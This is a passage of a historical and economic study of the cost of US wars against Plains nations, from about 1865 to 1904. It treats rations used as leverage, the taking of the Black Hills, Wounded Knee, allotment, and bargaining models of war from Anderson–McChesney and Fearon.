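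In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (2024), Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones measured how the loss of the bison affected the nations that had depended on them. They compared these nations with others that had not relied on bison, and distinguished gradual losses from the rapid slaughter after 1870. To measure living standards, they used, among other evidence, the heights of thousands of Native people, which the anthropologist Franz Boas and his assistants recorded around the 1890s. People in the bison nations had been among the tallest in the world, but those born after the slaughter had no height advantage. By the early twentieth century child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the others, and in recent decades their income per head has been about 25 per cent lower.

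The study shows how little these nations had to replace the bison with, though it does not measure military power. A people who could have turned quickly to cattle, crops or wages would have had some means of holding out after the herds were gone. The bison nations also lost wars and land in the same years, so the effect of losing the animals is hard to isolate. But the economists found that differences in farmland, self-government and the later division of reservations did not account for the income gap.

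### What the War Department counted

In February 1878 President Rutherford Hayes sent the Senate an official estimate of the cost of the Sioux war. It came to about $2.3 million and 283 soldiers killed. His *Special Message* lists the General of the Army and the heads of the quartermaster, commissary and ordnance departments as the officers who supplied the reports. The paymaster is not among them, so the total apparently excludes the soldiers' regular pay.

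In the Modoc War of 1872–73, a small Modoc band held off the Army in the lava beds of northern California. Dillon's *Costs of the Modoc War* quotes a quartermaster who put his department's cost at $355,000 "more than it would have been if no outbreak had occurred". The quartermaster-general later raised this to $411,068.18. The National Park Service's *Consequences* puts the cost of the Nez Perce war at $1,873,410.43, excluding private property.

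The table compares these figures with a rough estimate of what the government was paying anyway to maintain the troops involved, at $1,000 per soldier per year. A dash means only that the comparison uses no official figure for that campaign.

| Campaign | Troops | Killed on the Army's side | Native people killed | Official cost | Upkeep of the troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modoc, 1872–73 | Up to 1,000 | About 50 | 5–18 | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
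| Red River, August–December 1874 | About 3,000 | Fewer than 50 | Unknown, few in battle | – | $1.1 million |
| Great Sioux War, 1876–77 | Up to 9,500 | 283 | Perhaps 265 | $2.3 million | Up to $12 million |
| Nez Perce, 1877 | About 2,000 | 113 | Perhaps 100–150 | $1.9 million | $0.7 million |
| Geronimo, April–September 1886 | About 5,000 | Few | Almost none | – | $2.1 million |

The troop and casualty figures vary in quality. The Red River War figures come from two popular histories, *Red River Indian War 1874-1875* and Texapedia's *Broken Treaties and Vanishing Bison*. The figure of 9,500 troops for the Sioux war is a third of the Army, a share taken from a description of Hedren's work on Alibris, a bookseller's site. Those troops were not all in the field for the full fifteen months, so the $12 million figure is an upper limit.

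The two columns together put the cost of the Sioux war at about $14 million at most, less than half the Peace Commission's figure for the Cheyenne war of 1864–65. At the $2 million per regiment that officials used in the 1860s, the maximum would be nearer $24 million and the saving much smaller. The wars differed more clearly in their results, since the Cheyenne were fighting again two years after their treaty, while the Lakota never fought another war on that scale.

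Most of the secretary of war's total of $203 million for Indian wars in 1872–82 was presumably the ordinary expense of keeping troops in the West. The three official campaign costs in the table add up to less than $5 million. The secretary's total averages about $20 million a year, enough to maintain about 20,000 soldiers, or more than three-quarters of the Army.

The relevant cost of war depended on the decision being made. For a Congress deciding whether to have a western army, it was some $20 million a year. In the winter of 1875–76 the administration already had that army and was deciding whether to use it, which would add only a few million. At Walker's figure of $1.5 million a year for Sioux rations, $2.3 million would buy food for only about eighteen months. By that count, cost was no longer a reason to avoid war with the Lakota, though the government would in fact have to feed them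 after the war too.

The official figures also leave out Fort Assinniboine, which the Army built in northern Montana in 1879 because of the Nez Perce war. The need for it had largely passed by then, but the post stayed open until 1911. Native deaths are missing too. The U.S. Senate's *Resolution* of June 1879 asked about the soldiers, civilians, property and money lost in a list of recent Indian wars, but not about how many Native people had died. Officials could count these deaths when asked. In 1874, Dillon notes, the Senate had requested such figures for the previous year, and Commissioner Smith reported 405 Indians killed by troops, and 48 soldiers and 44 citizens killed by Indians. His list of 18 Modoc dead included eight women and three children.

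### Walker's forecast

Walker predicted in late 1872 that the most powerful Indian nations would be helpless within three years. He was right about the southern Plains, where the last large Comanche band surrendered at Fort Sill in June 1875, but wrong about the Sioux, who fought at the Little Bighorn seven months after his deadline. Most Lakota resistance ended in 1877, about two years later than he predicted. At Walker's figure of $3 million a year, two more years of rations would have added $6 million, far less than the cost of the general war he feared.

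He was less accurate about how the Sioux would be defeated. He had expected columns from two railways to crush them from both sides, but the northern railway was not there. The Sioux lost mainly because of winter attacks, the loss of horses, and pressure on relatives at the agencies. He also expected three peaceful summers to end all danger in Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico, but the Utes fought in Colorado in 1879, and some of the Apache held out until 1886.

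His forecast also assumed that the government would keep feeding people and wait. It did neither consistently, and it paid for several years of rations and then for the war they were meant to prevent. The war of 1876 began when officials ordered the northern bands onto reservations during the winter and sent troops after those who did not come.

### Five thousand soldiers for fewer than forty people

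Fighting a small group in difficult country never became cheap per person. The National Park Service's *Modoc War* cites estimates that the war cost $10,000 for each Modoc warrior, which fits the quartermaster-general's figure if there were about forty warriors. The Nez Perce war cost between $4,200 and $4,500 for each of the 418 to 448 people who surrendered with Chief Joseph.

The extreme case was the pursuit of Geronimo and Naiche, Chiricahua Apache leaders who fled towards the mountains of northern Mexico in March 1886 with fewer than forty people, about half of them women and children. General Nelson Miles had some 5,000 soldiers, nearly a fifth of the Army. Their upkeep for five months cost about $2.1 million, or roughly $55,000 for each person they were chasing. Sherman had complained in 1867 that fifty warriors could tie down three thousand men. The ratio in 1886 was worse, and the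 reason was the same. Most of the troops were guarding places that the Apache might attack.

That arithmetic had helped persuade senators to try treaties in 1867, but it persuaded nobody in authority to leave the Chiricahua alone in 1886. Sherman had faced several nations with thousands of warriors between them, and at $60,000 a warrior the government could not have afforded to fight them all. Miles faced one small band that others were unlikely to join, so even at $55,000 a head, the government could finish the war for less than a tenth of what it spent on the Army each year.

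The soldiers failed to catch Geronimo and his band. Two Chiricahua scouts, Kayitah and Martine, climbed to his camp in Mexico and persuaded him to talk, and he surrendered on 4 September. The Army put him on a train to Florida as a prisoner and also imprisoned the two scouts there.

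## What happened to rations, land and lives once fighting was cheap

The Army held Geronimo's people and several hundred Chiricahua who had not joined him as prisoners of war for twenty-seven years, and it issued them rations. Other defeated nations were treated similarly. Once war was cheap, the government could have killed those who resisted confinement or let them starve, and sometimes it did, but it went on buying beef for most of them for decades. However, it stopped bargaining. After the Lakota closed a road, the government agreed in 1868 to remove three forts and guarantee them a large territory. By 1877 Congress was taking land from people who depended on government food, and by 1903 it no longer needed even their formal consent. The government still showed some restraint about killing and kept feeding people, with conditions attached, but it showed little restraint over their land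 and self-government.

### The Black Hills

In his 1875 report the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Edward Smith, recalled that only seven years earlier the United States had been "willing to make any promise" to the Sioux in return for a railway across the Plains. He then described with some satisfaction how little remained of those promises. Settlers were occupying the Nebraska hunting lands, soldiers were in every part of the reservation, and thousands of miners were digging in the Black Hills.

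That June, on President Grant's orders, the secretary of the interior had appointed a commission under Senator William Allison of Iowa to buy the right to mine there. Smith wrote the commission's instructions, which Allison, Terry and colleagues printed in their *Report of the Commission Appointed to Treat with the Sioux Indians* (1875). He pointed out in them that the four years of food promised in the 1868 treaty were over. The Sioux now lived on "the annual charity of Congress", and if Congress refused it they would have to go hungry or raid the settlements.

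The council opened near the Red Cloud agency on 20 September. The commissioners thought most of the people there would sell for a high price and that a smaller, younger group would not sell at all. Many of the chiefs who named terms asked for food. Red Cloud wanted cattle, flour, coffee and much else for seven generations. Spotted Tail wanted a sum large enough for his people to live on the interest for ever, and Spotted Bear asked for $70 million.

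The commissioners called these demands extraordinary, but they seem less so when compared with the government's own figures. Congress had voted about $1.7 million to support the Sioux that year. At 5 per cent interest, a permanent fund would need $34 million to pay that much every year, which is within the $30–50 million that an agent and other officials said the hills were worth. At the same rate, $70 million would have yielded $100 a year for each of 35,000 people, compared with the $75 that Walker had given as the cost of a ration. Spotted Tail was asking for much the same thing as Walker had proposed in his endowment plan.

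The commissioners offered either $400,000 a year for a mining licence, which the United States could cancel at two years' notice, or $6 million in fifteen equal payments to buy the hills outright. Three-quarters of the yearly sum could be spent on food. Allison and colleagues admitted that feeding the Sioux would cost far more than that. Congress was already paying for their food, so much of the price would have replaced existing spending. The Sioux greeted the offer with "derisive laughter".

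The commissioners then unanimously advised Congress to settle the terms itself and, if the Sioux refused them, to withhold every supply that the treaty did not require. They believed that the Sioux were "not in condition to resist". The Little Bighorn proved them wrong within a year, but Congress still took their advice. On 15 August 1876, seven weeks after the battle, it passed a law that became known as "sell or starve". The law provided $1 million for Sioux food but barred any more until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their rights to the country outside the reservation.

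That autumn a commission under George Manypenny, a former commissioner of Indian affairs, took an agreement to the agencies. About a tenth of the adult men signed, though the 1868 treaty required three-quarters. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877.

In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the Black Hills without just compensation. It upheld a valuation of $17.1 million for 1877, nearly three times Allison's offer, and interest brought the award to more than $100 million. Government lawyers had argued that the rations paid for the land. The court accepted a finding that the rations were meant to compensate the Sioux for depriving them of their way of life, not to pay for the hills. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land.

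Young, Taylor and Walker had all compared the cost of feeding with the cost of fighting, but none of them put a value on what the government might win. A victory over the Lakota could give the government the Black Hills, but it would not save the cost of their rations, because they would still need food after a defeat. The War Department put the extra cost of the Sioux war at $2.3 million, and a court later valued the land at more than seven times that amount. Officials may not have weighed the cost of war against the value of the land, because in 1875 Allison's commission still doubted that the hills held enough gold to be worth mining. But a comparison that leaves out the land cannot explain why the government fought people it was going to feed either way.

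### Food for work and school

The agreement of 1877 promised more food than the treaty had. The government was to feed the Sioux until they could support themselves, with a daily ration of a pound and a half of beef and half a pound each of flour and corn. But the rations were conditional. Once there was a school, a family would get no ration for a child between six and fourteen who did not attend regularly. On land fit for farming, rations would go only to people who worked and to their families, with an exception for the old and the sick.

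Both conditions follow the recommendations of Allison and colleagues. People said that the government would not have to fight the Sioux as long as it fed them. The commissioners replied that if it did nothing else, it would face the same choice in fifty years, with more Sioux to feed. They counted nearly $13 million in appropriations over six years and saw no progress towards self-support. They conceded that Americans regarded forcing a man to work as making him a slave, but they defended forcing people to work by what they called "the tyrant's plea necessity" and cited conscription and the vagrancy laws.

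At first agents could do little to make people work or send their children to school in return for rations. An act of March 1875 already required able-bodied men between eighteen and forty-five to work for their supplies, though the secretary of the interior could exempt whole nations. But there was little useful work to require at the Red Cloud and Spotted Tail agencies, where the commissioners found the land too dry to farm without expensive irrigation. They also counted more than 2,000 children around Red Cloud's agency and found no school. The Lakota later moved to other agencies, and the government built schools. In 1893 Congress let the secretary of the interior stop rations for children who had not attended. Two years later it forbade agents to withhold food to make parents agree to schools in other states, which suggests that some had been doing so.

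### Lives after the wars

Officials used hunger most directly on the Northern Cheyenne. After they surrendered in 1877, the government sent most of them to Indian Territory, where many fell sick. In September 1878 about 300 set out for home. Some killed settlers in Kansas, more than forty according to the state's governor. In October the Army caught about 150 of the group in Nebraska and held them at Fort Robinson. They told officers they would rather die than go back.

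The secretary of war sent the Senate a summary of the Army's dispatches about what followed. General Sheridan complained that the prisoners were a source of "great inconvenience and expense", but he wanted them sent south to deter others, not to save money. He thought that if one band could leave without punishment, no others would stay on their reservations. On 3 January 1879 officers told the headmen that they had to go. When they refused, the post's commander cut off food and fuel for 49 men, 51 women and 48 children. That same week, Sheridan himself could not see how to move them through such cold without warm clothing. The commander offered to feed the children, but the Cheyenne refused that too. At about ten at night on 9 January they used hidden guns to shoot two sentries and jumped from the windows. Soldiers killed about thirty people that night and about sixty in all by the end of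 the pursuit. On 10 January the Army's adjutant-general telegraphed that the Indian Office could spend up to $500 on warm clothing for the Cheyenne.

Neglect probably killed more people in one winter than the Army killed at Wounded Knee. The Piegan of Montana, part of the Blackfeet, were no threat to anyone and had not fought the United States since Colonel Baker attacked their camp in 1870. When the last buffalo herds disappeared in 1883, their agency had far too little food to make up for the loss, and between 400 and 600 people starved to death that winter.

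The events that led to Wounded Knee began with another sale of land. In 1889 a commission that included Crook collected signatures from three-quarters of the Lakota men, enough this time to break up the Great Sioux Reservation and open about nine million acres. The commissioners had told the Lakota that signing would not affect their rations. Within weeks, the Indian Office cut the beef issue by two million pounds at the Rosebud agency and one million at Pine Ridge, because Congress had reduced the Sioux food appropriation from $1 million to $900,000. Crops failed in a drought, and measles and influenza killed many children.

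In 1890 many Lakota took up the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised the return of the dead and the buffalo. One Sioux agent blamed some of their defiance on the smaller beef ration and reported that people were eating the cows and oxen he had issued for breeding and farm work. The dance alone did not lead to fighting. Thomas Morgan, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, had not visited the Dakota Sioux, but he had been among the Cheyenne, Arapaho, Comanche and Kiowa, where people also expected a messiah. He saw no cause for alarm there and judged that the agents and their Native police had complete control. He warned that people who stood to gain from "the movement of troops" might provoke a needless and costly war.

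The Army sent thousands of troops to the Lakota reservations in November. On 19 December their commander, General Nelson Miles, telegraphed that the Lakota had often been living on half or two-thirds rations, and that only Congress could solve the problem, by keeping its agreements. Ten days later, soldiers of the 7th Cavalry were disarming Big Foot's band of about 350 Miniconjou at Wounded Knee Creek when a shot went off. The soldiers killed at least 150 people, perhaps as many as 300, many of them women and children. Twenty-five soldiers died, some probably from one another's fire. Charles Eastman, a Dakota physician who had come to Pine Ridge that year as the agency's doctor, treated the survivors. *U.S. Indian Policy, 1865-1890* (Eick, 2008) follows his career.

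James Mooney, an ethnologist who investigated the outbreak for the government, estimated that the campaign cost about $1.2 million. Congress had been saving $100,000 a year by cutting rations, so one month of trouble cost about twelve times the annual saving. Even in 1890, when the army had railways and telegraphs and no free Lakota bands were left to fight, feeding the Lakota cost less than a campaign. Congress cut the food anyway, as it had failed to pay for it in 1868, because the cut was certain to save money and might not lead to war.

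### Why the feeding went on

Congress voted $1.1 million for Sioux food in 1875 and $900,000 in 1889, a fall of less than a fifth, while the danger of war almost disappeared. The cost of the whole Indian service also stayed high. The figures below come from the Treasury's accounts, the school appropriations and the census. The exception is the 1880 population, which is the range given in Jackson's *A Century of Dishonor* (1881), an attack on the government's record that helped to start a reform movement.

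| Year | Cost of the Indian service | Of which schools | Native population outside Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | $5.9 million | $75,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| 1890 | $6.7 million | $1.4 million | 248,000 |
| 1900 | $10.2 million | $2.9 million | 237,000 |

Most Native people never lived on government rations. Jackson counted 130,000 who supported themselves. The fall in population is hard to measure because the early totals were estimates, but war caused little of it. By the census's count, regular troops killed 4,363 Native people between 1866 and 1891. Walker's population estimate for the early 1870s was about 63,000 higher than the 1900 census count. Disease, hunger and errors in the early estimates must account for nearly all of that difference. By 1910 the population had begun to recover, reaching about 266,000.

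The simplest explanation for the steady food bill is that the buffalo were gone. A people without game, on land too dry to farm, had to eat at someone's expense or die. Walker had treated food as the price of avoiding a war, but for the Lakota after 1877 it was closer to a fixed cost, which the government would bear whether or not it had fought them. Allison and colleagues wrote that Congress had made its appropriations on the theory that "either starvation or a border war" would follow without them. After the surrenders, the danger of a border war shrank, but the danger of starvation did not.

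But need alone did not guarantee food, since Congress let the Piegan starve while it kept paying to feed the Lakota. Treaty obligations may explain part of the difference. After 1877 the government was under a promise to feed the Sioux until they could feed themselves, which probably helped to keep the money coming but did not prevent the cut of 1889. The promise also cannot explain why Congress fed the Sioux between the end of the four-year ration and 1877, or why it fed the Kiowa and Comanche, whose treaty included no food ration.

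The influence of eastern reformers does more to explain why the government held back from killing Native people than why it fed them. *Education for Extinction* (Adams 1995) describes a network of reformers that grew up after 1879, when newspapers reported the forced removal of the Ponca and the flight of the Northern Cheyenne. The Indian Rights Association kept a lobbyist in Washington and sent its own investigators to the reservations. Adams also notes that once the nations had lost their power to fight, talk of a military solution seemed inhumane to almost everyone. Their defeat therefore made violence both cheaper and harder to justify. But the same reformers wanted to end rations as soon as possible because they thought rations taught dependence.

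Contractors had an interest in keeping the rations going. Eick cites the historian Francis Prucha's judgement that supplying goods to Native nations was a multimillion-dollar business by the 1870s. An agent earned $1,500 a year and could make more by certifying short deliveries as complete, and in 1873 Congress created five inspectors to catch such fraud. Western cattlemen and freighters surely defended this trade in Congress, but they could not stop the cut in beef rations, and they could sell to the army as well as to an agency.

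Fear of a new outbreak is the best explanation for the difference between the Lakota and the Piegan. The Lakota numbered many thousands, had beaten the Army within living memory and lived near growing settlements. If this is right, the cost of war continued to restrain the government well after 1877, though less strongly, and this protected nations that could still make war expensive better than those that had kept the peace. The comparison rests on only two cases, and bad administration also contributed to the Piegan famine.

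### Hunger as policy in Canada

Canada had even stronger reasons to avoid war. In the 1870s the United States was spending almost as much each year on its western Army as the Canadian government spent in total. Canada began policing its plains in 1874 with about 300 mounted men. Its ministers also argued that feeding was cheaper than fighting. The Cree bargained for help during famine in Treaty 6, which most of their chiefs in the region signed in 1876.

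The buffalo disappeared from the Canadian plains in 1879, and officials soon used the famine to pressure bands to settle on reserves. Edgar Dewdney, the Indian commissioner, refused regular rations to bands that would not take treaty and live where the government chose. Big Bear, the leading Cree chief outside the treaty, wanted better terms and a large block of neighbouring reserves. He held out until December 1882, when his followers were starving near Fort Walsh, in the Cypress Hills. The government then closed the fort and stopped issuing food there, which forced the Cree to scatter northward. In April 1882, Prime Minister John A. Macdonald had assured Parliament that agents were refusing food until people were "on the verge of starvation", to reduce the expense.

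Saving on rations proved a false economy in Canada too. In April 1885 some of Big Bear's warriors killed nine people at Frog Lake, including an Indian agent who had refused them rations. Métis settlers on the Saskatchewan had already risen over their land claims. Canada moved several thousand soldiers west, mostly on its unfinished Pacific railway, at a cost of about $5 million, and hanged eight Native men that November. It had avoided a long war with the Cree for a decade, but hunger had let it control where they lived before it had an army on the plains.

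### From feeding to schooling

While Congress was paying for food that it no longer needed to buy peace, officials began to use the cost argument to support schools. In the mid-1870s the Commissioner of Indian Affairs claimed that schools would cost more than idleness over any five years, but far less than policing and punishing an uneducated generation. The textbook *The American Promise* reports that in 1877, when Congress voted money for Indian schools, one congressman reasoned that educating Indians was less expensive than killing them.

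The best-known version of the cost argument came from Carl Schurz, secretary of the interior from 1877 to 1881. According to Adams, Schurz estimated that it cost nearly a million dollars to kill an Indian in war and only $1,200 to give an Indian child eight years of schooling. In his July 1881 essay *Present Aspects of the Indian Problem*, he argued for a policy that would not obstruct the country's development and recommended work, education and individual ownership of land.

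The first of his two numbers repeats the claim that senators and Taylor had made in the 1860s, which was several times too high even then. The second probably came from Hampton, a Virginia school for freed slaves that took in Native pupils from 1878. According to *Indian Education at Hampton and Carlisle* (Harper's New Monthly Magazine, 1881), the government paid $150 a year for each of these pupils, or exactly $1,200 over eight years. Private donors covered another $60–70 a year, which brought the true cost to about $1,700 over eight years.

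Even with both figures corrected, a school place cost far less than a death in battle. But the comparison is weak because by 1881 the government was not choosing between the two. Henry Teller, who became secretary of the interior in 1882, made a more careful comparison. Adams reports that Teller calculated war and frontier defence had cost over $22 million a year for ten years, nearly four times the cost of schooling 30,000 children for a year. His schooling estimate works out at about $190 a child, close to Hampton's full cost. However, most of the $22 million presumably went on the ordinary upkeep of the western Army.

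Schooling saved money if it replaced rations, and this was the reformers' real economic case. Commissioner Morgan described the choice as fighting, feeding or educating Indians, and called feeding wasteful. He also expected schooling to free up land. Adams quotes him as saying that "a wild Indian requires a thousand acres to roam over", while an educated farmer could support a family on a small tract. Yet the saving was slow to appear. The Chemawa American (1903), the paper of a government school in Oregon, complained that the government spent hundreds of dollars teaching a pupil to work and then sent him home "to be supported in idleness". The Red Man, published at the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania, objected that the Indian Bureau had once received four to five million dollars a year and now received eight to sixteen million.

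The schools were also a means of control. Richard Pratt, the officer who founded Carlisle in 1879, first taught prisoners from the Red River War. The Indian Office sent him to recruit children from the Lakota agencies, partly because the pupils would be hostages for their parents' good behaviour. Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages, and disease spread easily in the dormitories. In 2024 the Interior Department reported that at least 973 children had died in the federal boarding-school system.

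### Police and courts

Control inside the reservations became cheap as well. In 1878 Congress authorised police forces recruited from the nations themselves. A police private earned $60 a year, while a soldier cost about $1,000. The police handed out rations, took the census and arrested people for theft or drunkenness. By Eick's count, forty agencies had police within two years and fifty-nine by 1890. That December, Lakota police killed Sitting Bull while trying to arrest him.

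At first, agents acted as both prosecutor and judge. From 1883 the Indian Office set up courts with Native judges, which tried minor crimes and punished dances, plural marriage and the work of medicine men. The agent had to approve every decision. Eick compares the system to British indirect rule because the judges kept their posts only while they stayed loyal to the agent. In 1885 Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over murder and other major crimes on reservations. Chiefs who had bargained with generals in 1868 now needed an agent's permission to leave the reservation. Native policemen and judges could sometimes protect their people from worse treatment, but had little power to change the policy.

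### Allotment and Lone Wolf

Reformers planned to end both rations and reservations through allotment, the division of an Indian nation's land into private farms. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, gave 160 acres to each head of a family and smaller plots to others. The government would hold the title in trust for twenty-five years so that nobody could cheat the owner out of the land, and it could sell settlers whatever land was left over. Adams explains that reformers saw allotment partly as protection. Herbert Welsh, who founded the Indian Rights Association, said that a reservation farmer had no security, because as soon as his crops did well, a white neighbour would want the land and Congress would move the farmer.

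Individual title did little to protect Native land. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Roughly two-thirds of the loss was land that the government declared surplus or persuaded nations to cede. Most of the rest was allotted land that its owners sold, or lost to taxes and debt, after Congress loosened the trust restrictions in the early twentieth century. The loss required no fighting and was larger than anything the Plains nations gave up in the treaties of 1867–68. It came when the government was spending almost nothing on Indian wars.

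Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, tried to stop one of these transfers in court. The 1867 Medicine Lodge treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche had the same three-quarters rule for land cessions as the Lakota treaty. In 1892 federal negotiators collected signatures for an agreement to allot the reservation and sell the remainder, more than two million acres. The Kiowa said that interpreters had misled them and that many signatures were false. The Interior Department itself reported that the signatures fell short of three-quarters. Congress changed the terms and enacted the agreement in 1900, and settlers drew lots for the farms the next summer.

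In January 1903, the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress had full power over the property of Native nations and could break treaties with them. The justices presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and refused to look into fraud or missing signatures. Anyone with a complaint had to take it to Congress, and most Native people could not vote in congressional elections.

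In 1904, the year after the ruling, Congress applied it to the Lakota. The Brulé of the Rosebud reservation had signed an agreement to sell the government about 416,000 acres for a fixed sum of a little over $1 million, but members of Congress did not want to spend the money. They opened the land to settlers without a new vote of three-quarters of the Brulé men, and arranged to pay the Brulé only as settlers paid for their farms, so the purchase cost the Treasury almost nothing.

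## Economic models of when the stronger side bargains, 1994 to the present

When Congress opened the Rosebud land in 1904 without a new vote by the Brulé, it did not risk war. A century earlier, the United States had bought land by treaty from nations it was often afraid to fight. Since 1994, economists and political scientists have tried to explain such changes with general bargaining models, in which a strong side negotiates because fighting would cost it more. These scholars disagree about whose costs matter, and about whether lowering the cost of war leads to more fighting or only to worse terms for the weaker side.

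### Raid or trade?

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied a model from research on legal disputes to land claimed by both settlers and Native nations. People who sue each other usually settle, because a trial costs both sides money and each can guess roughly what a court would decide. In the land model, each side could drop its claim or press it, and if both pressed, they could agree on a price or fight. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides gain from a deal that gives each about what it could expect from a war. Such deals are harder to reach when the sides disagree about who would win, when nobody is sure who has the right to sell, or when the people who choose to fight do not bear the losses.

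The two economists then compared the numbers of battles and treaties. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of the article, puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830. Anderson and McChesney blamed much of the change on the rise of a standing army.

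They argue that the choice between war and purchase depended on who paid for the fighting. When settlers who wanted Native land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, they had good reason to try to buy it peacefully. Once federal troops did the fighting, settlers and railway companies got the land while taxpayers across the country paid for the campaign. A permanent army also created professional soldiers whose careers could benefit from war. Thomas Jefferson had seen the first of these problems in 1792, when he wrote that if a few intruders' settlements started an Indian war, they would cost the country's other inhabitants "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it would be cheaper, and more just, to send troops against the intruders.

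The standing army is hard to blame on its own because it moved west together with the settlers and the railways, and any of the three could have caused more fighting. Settlement alone put pressure on Native land. Between 1790 and 1871, a nation was more likely to give up land in a given decade if settlers had reached the neighbouring county, even in small numbers. Wars also led Congress to raise troops, so a larger Army may have been a result of the fighting as well as a cause. Writers who blame the army also disagree about when the standing army began. Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal power, dates it to 1865. The United States had regular troops well before either date.

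The counts may exaggerate the change. Friedman (2014) warns that many small fights in the Indian wars probably went unrecorded, and that much of what scholars know comes from Army records. If soldiers wrote reports and settlers usually did not, the number of known battles would rise when soldiers took over the fighting, even if the violence stayed the same. The number of treaties, by contrast, understates later bargaining. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 ratified treaties between 1778 and 1868. Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871, but federal negotiators went on making agreements under another name, including the ones that broke up the Sioux and Kiowa reservations.

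Even before there was a large army, settlers could pass on the cost of war. The historian Chris Bray, in History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* (2008), points out that settler paramilitaries drew federal money for raids on Native villages, and that the early United States found armed force wherever it needed it. From 1828 the Treasury repaid states and territories for such campaigns. Colorado volunteers, not regulars, carried out the massacre at Sand Creek. The important distinction therefore seems to be whether the people who wanted a war had to pay for it, and a standing army was only one way to avoid paying.

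The claim about soldiers' careers has weaker support. The American Conservative cites Sherman's complaint in 1866 that he could not see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war". But officers who wanted promotion were not always eager for a campaign. Sherman also defended Harney for feeding the Lakota, and Miles wanted Congress to keep its agreements with them.

In *Trade or raid* (2021), Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso tested the idea on an earlier case, that of the Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada, and their Mi'kmaq neighbours in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Both peoples made decisions by consensus, so a small group that stood to gain from a raid had to persuade the people who would suffer the reprisals, and it usually failed. Until the British deported the Acadians in 1755, the two peoples mostly traded, and the Acadians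 lived better than the colonists of Quebec, who had a much stronger government. This supports Anderson and McChesney's view that war becomes more likely when its costs fall on other people. But it is only one case, and the Acadians, who had no effective colonial government behind them, may have kept the peace because they would have lost a war.

### How much the weaker side can get

Anderson and McChesney asked when the two sides would trade. A model by the political scientist James Fearon shows how to calculate how much the weaker side could get if they did. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war wastes resources, both sides would have been better off agreeing on the same outcome without fighting. He asked what stops them from agreeing beforehand.

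He gives the example of two people who must divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each on average, $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The strong side wins a war with probability *p* and then takes it all, and fighting costs it *c*, measured as a share of what is in dispute. War is therefore worth *p* − *c* to the strong side, which will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The most the weak side can get is what remains:

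1 − (*p* − *c*) = 1 − *p* + *c*

| Type of war | Strong side's chance of winning (*p*) | Cost to those who decide (*c*) | Most the weak side can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Costly, but those who decide pay only a tenth | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Cheap | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the costly war, the weak side can keep up to 50 per cent of what is in dispute, though it would win only one war in five. Of that, 20 per cent comes from its own strength and 30 per cent from the strong side's wish to avoid the expense. In the cheap war both sources have almost disappeared, and the weak side can keep 3 per cent. In the middle row, which adds Anderson and McChesney's point, the war is as expensive as in the first row, but the people who choose it can make others pay most of the expense, so they offer less than half as much. Fearon's model treats each country as a single actor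 and leaves out leaders who gain from wars that others pay for, though he considered such cases "very important empirically".

The formula gives a ceiling, but the weak side also has a minimum, which is what it could expect from fighting, 1 − *p* less its own losses. If its losses in a costly war would be 0.1, it will accept anything above 0.1, and the two sides could settle anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A strong side that can name its terms and refuse to discuss them will offer something near 0.1. A high cost of war therefore lets the weak side hold out for good terms but does not guarantee them.

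Because *c* is a share of what is in dispute, it can fall even if war becomes no cheaper. Gold in the Black Hills made the land more valuable and so reduced the relative cost of fighting for it. The War Department put the extra cost of the Sioux war at $2.3 million, about 13 per cent of the $17.1 million at which a court later valued the hills. The Powder River road, by contrast, was worth little compared with the cost of holding it, because in 1868 emigrants could no longer use it and there was another route to Montana, and Red Cloud got the forts removed. When *c* is larger than *p*, the strong side would lose by fighting even for the whole prize, so the weak side can keep everything.

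Fearon's model also differs from Anderson and McChesney's on what happens when the cost of war falls. In his model, as long as fighting costs something, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. A fall in cost therefore does not by itself cause a war, but it makes the terms of peace worse for the weaker side. This prediction fits the decades after 1877 well, when Native nations lost most of their remaining land, but hardly any of it in battle. The wars of the 1860s and 1870s still need explaining.

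One of Fearon's explanations is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If both people dividing the $100 are certain of victory, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no division can satisfy them both. A government that believed Commissioner Smith's estimate that Sitting Bull had fewer than three hundred men had no reason to offer him much. Fearon treats such a mistake as rational when each side knows something about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to hide or exaggerate it. This only partly fits the events of 1876, because Custer ignored what his own scouts told him.

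### Adding concern for the weaker side

The formula so far includes only the strong side's own losses, as cost-based restraint does. Suppose that the strong side also dislikes harming the weak side, and would give up a share *w* of what is in dispute to avoid the harm a war would do. War is then worth *p* − *c* − *w* to it, and the most the weak side can get rises to 1 − *p* + *c* + *w*. To keep a share *s*, the weak side needs

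*w* ≥ *s* − (1 − *p*) − *c*

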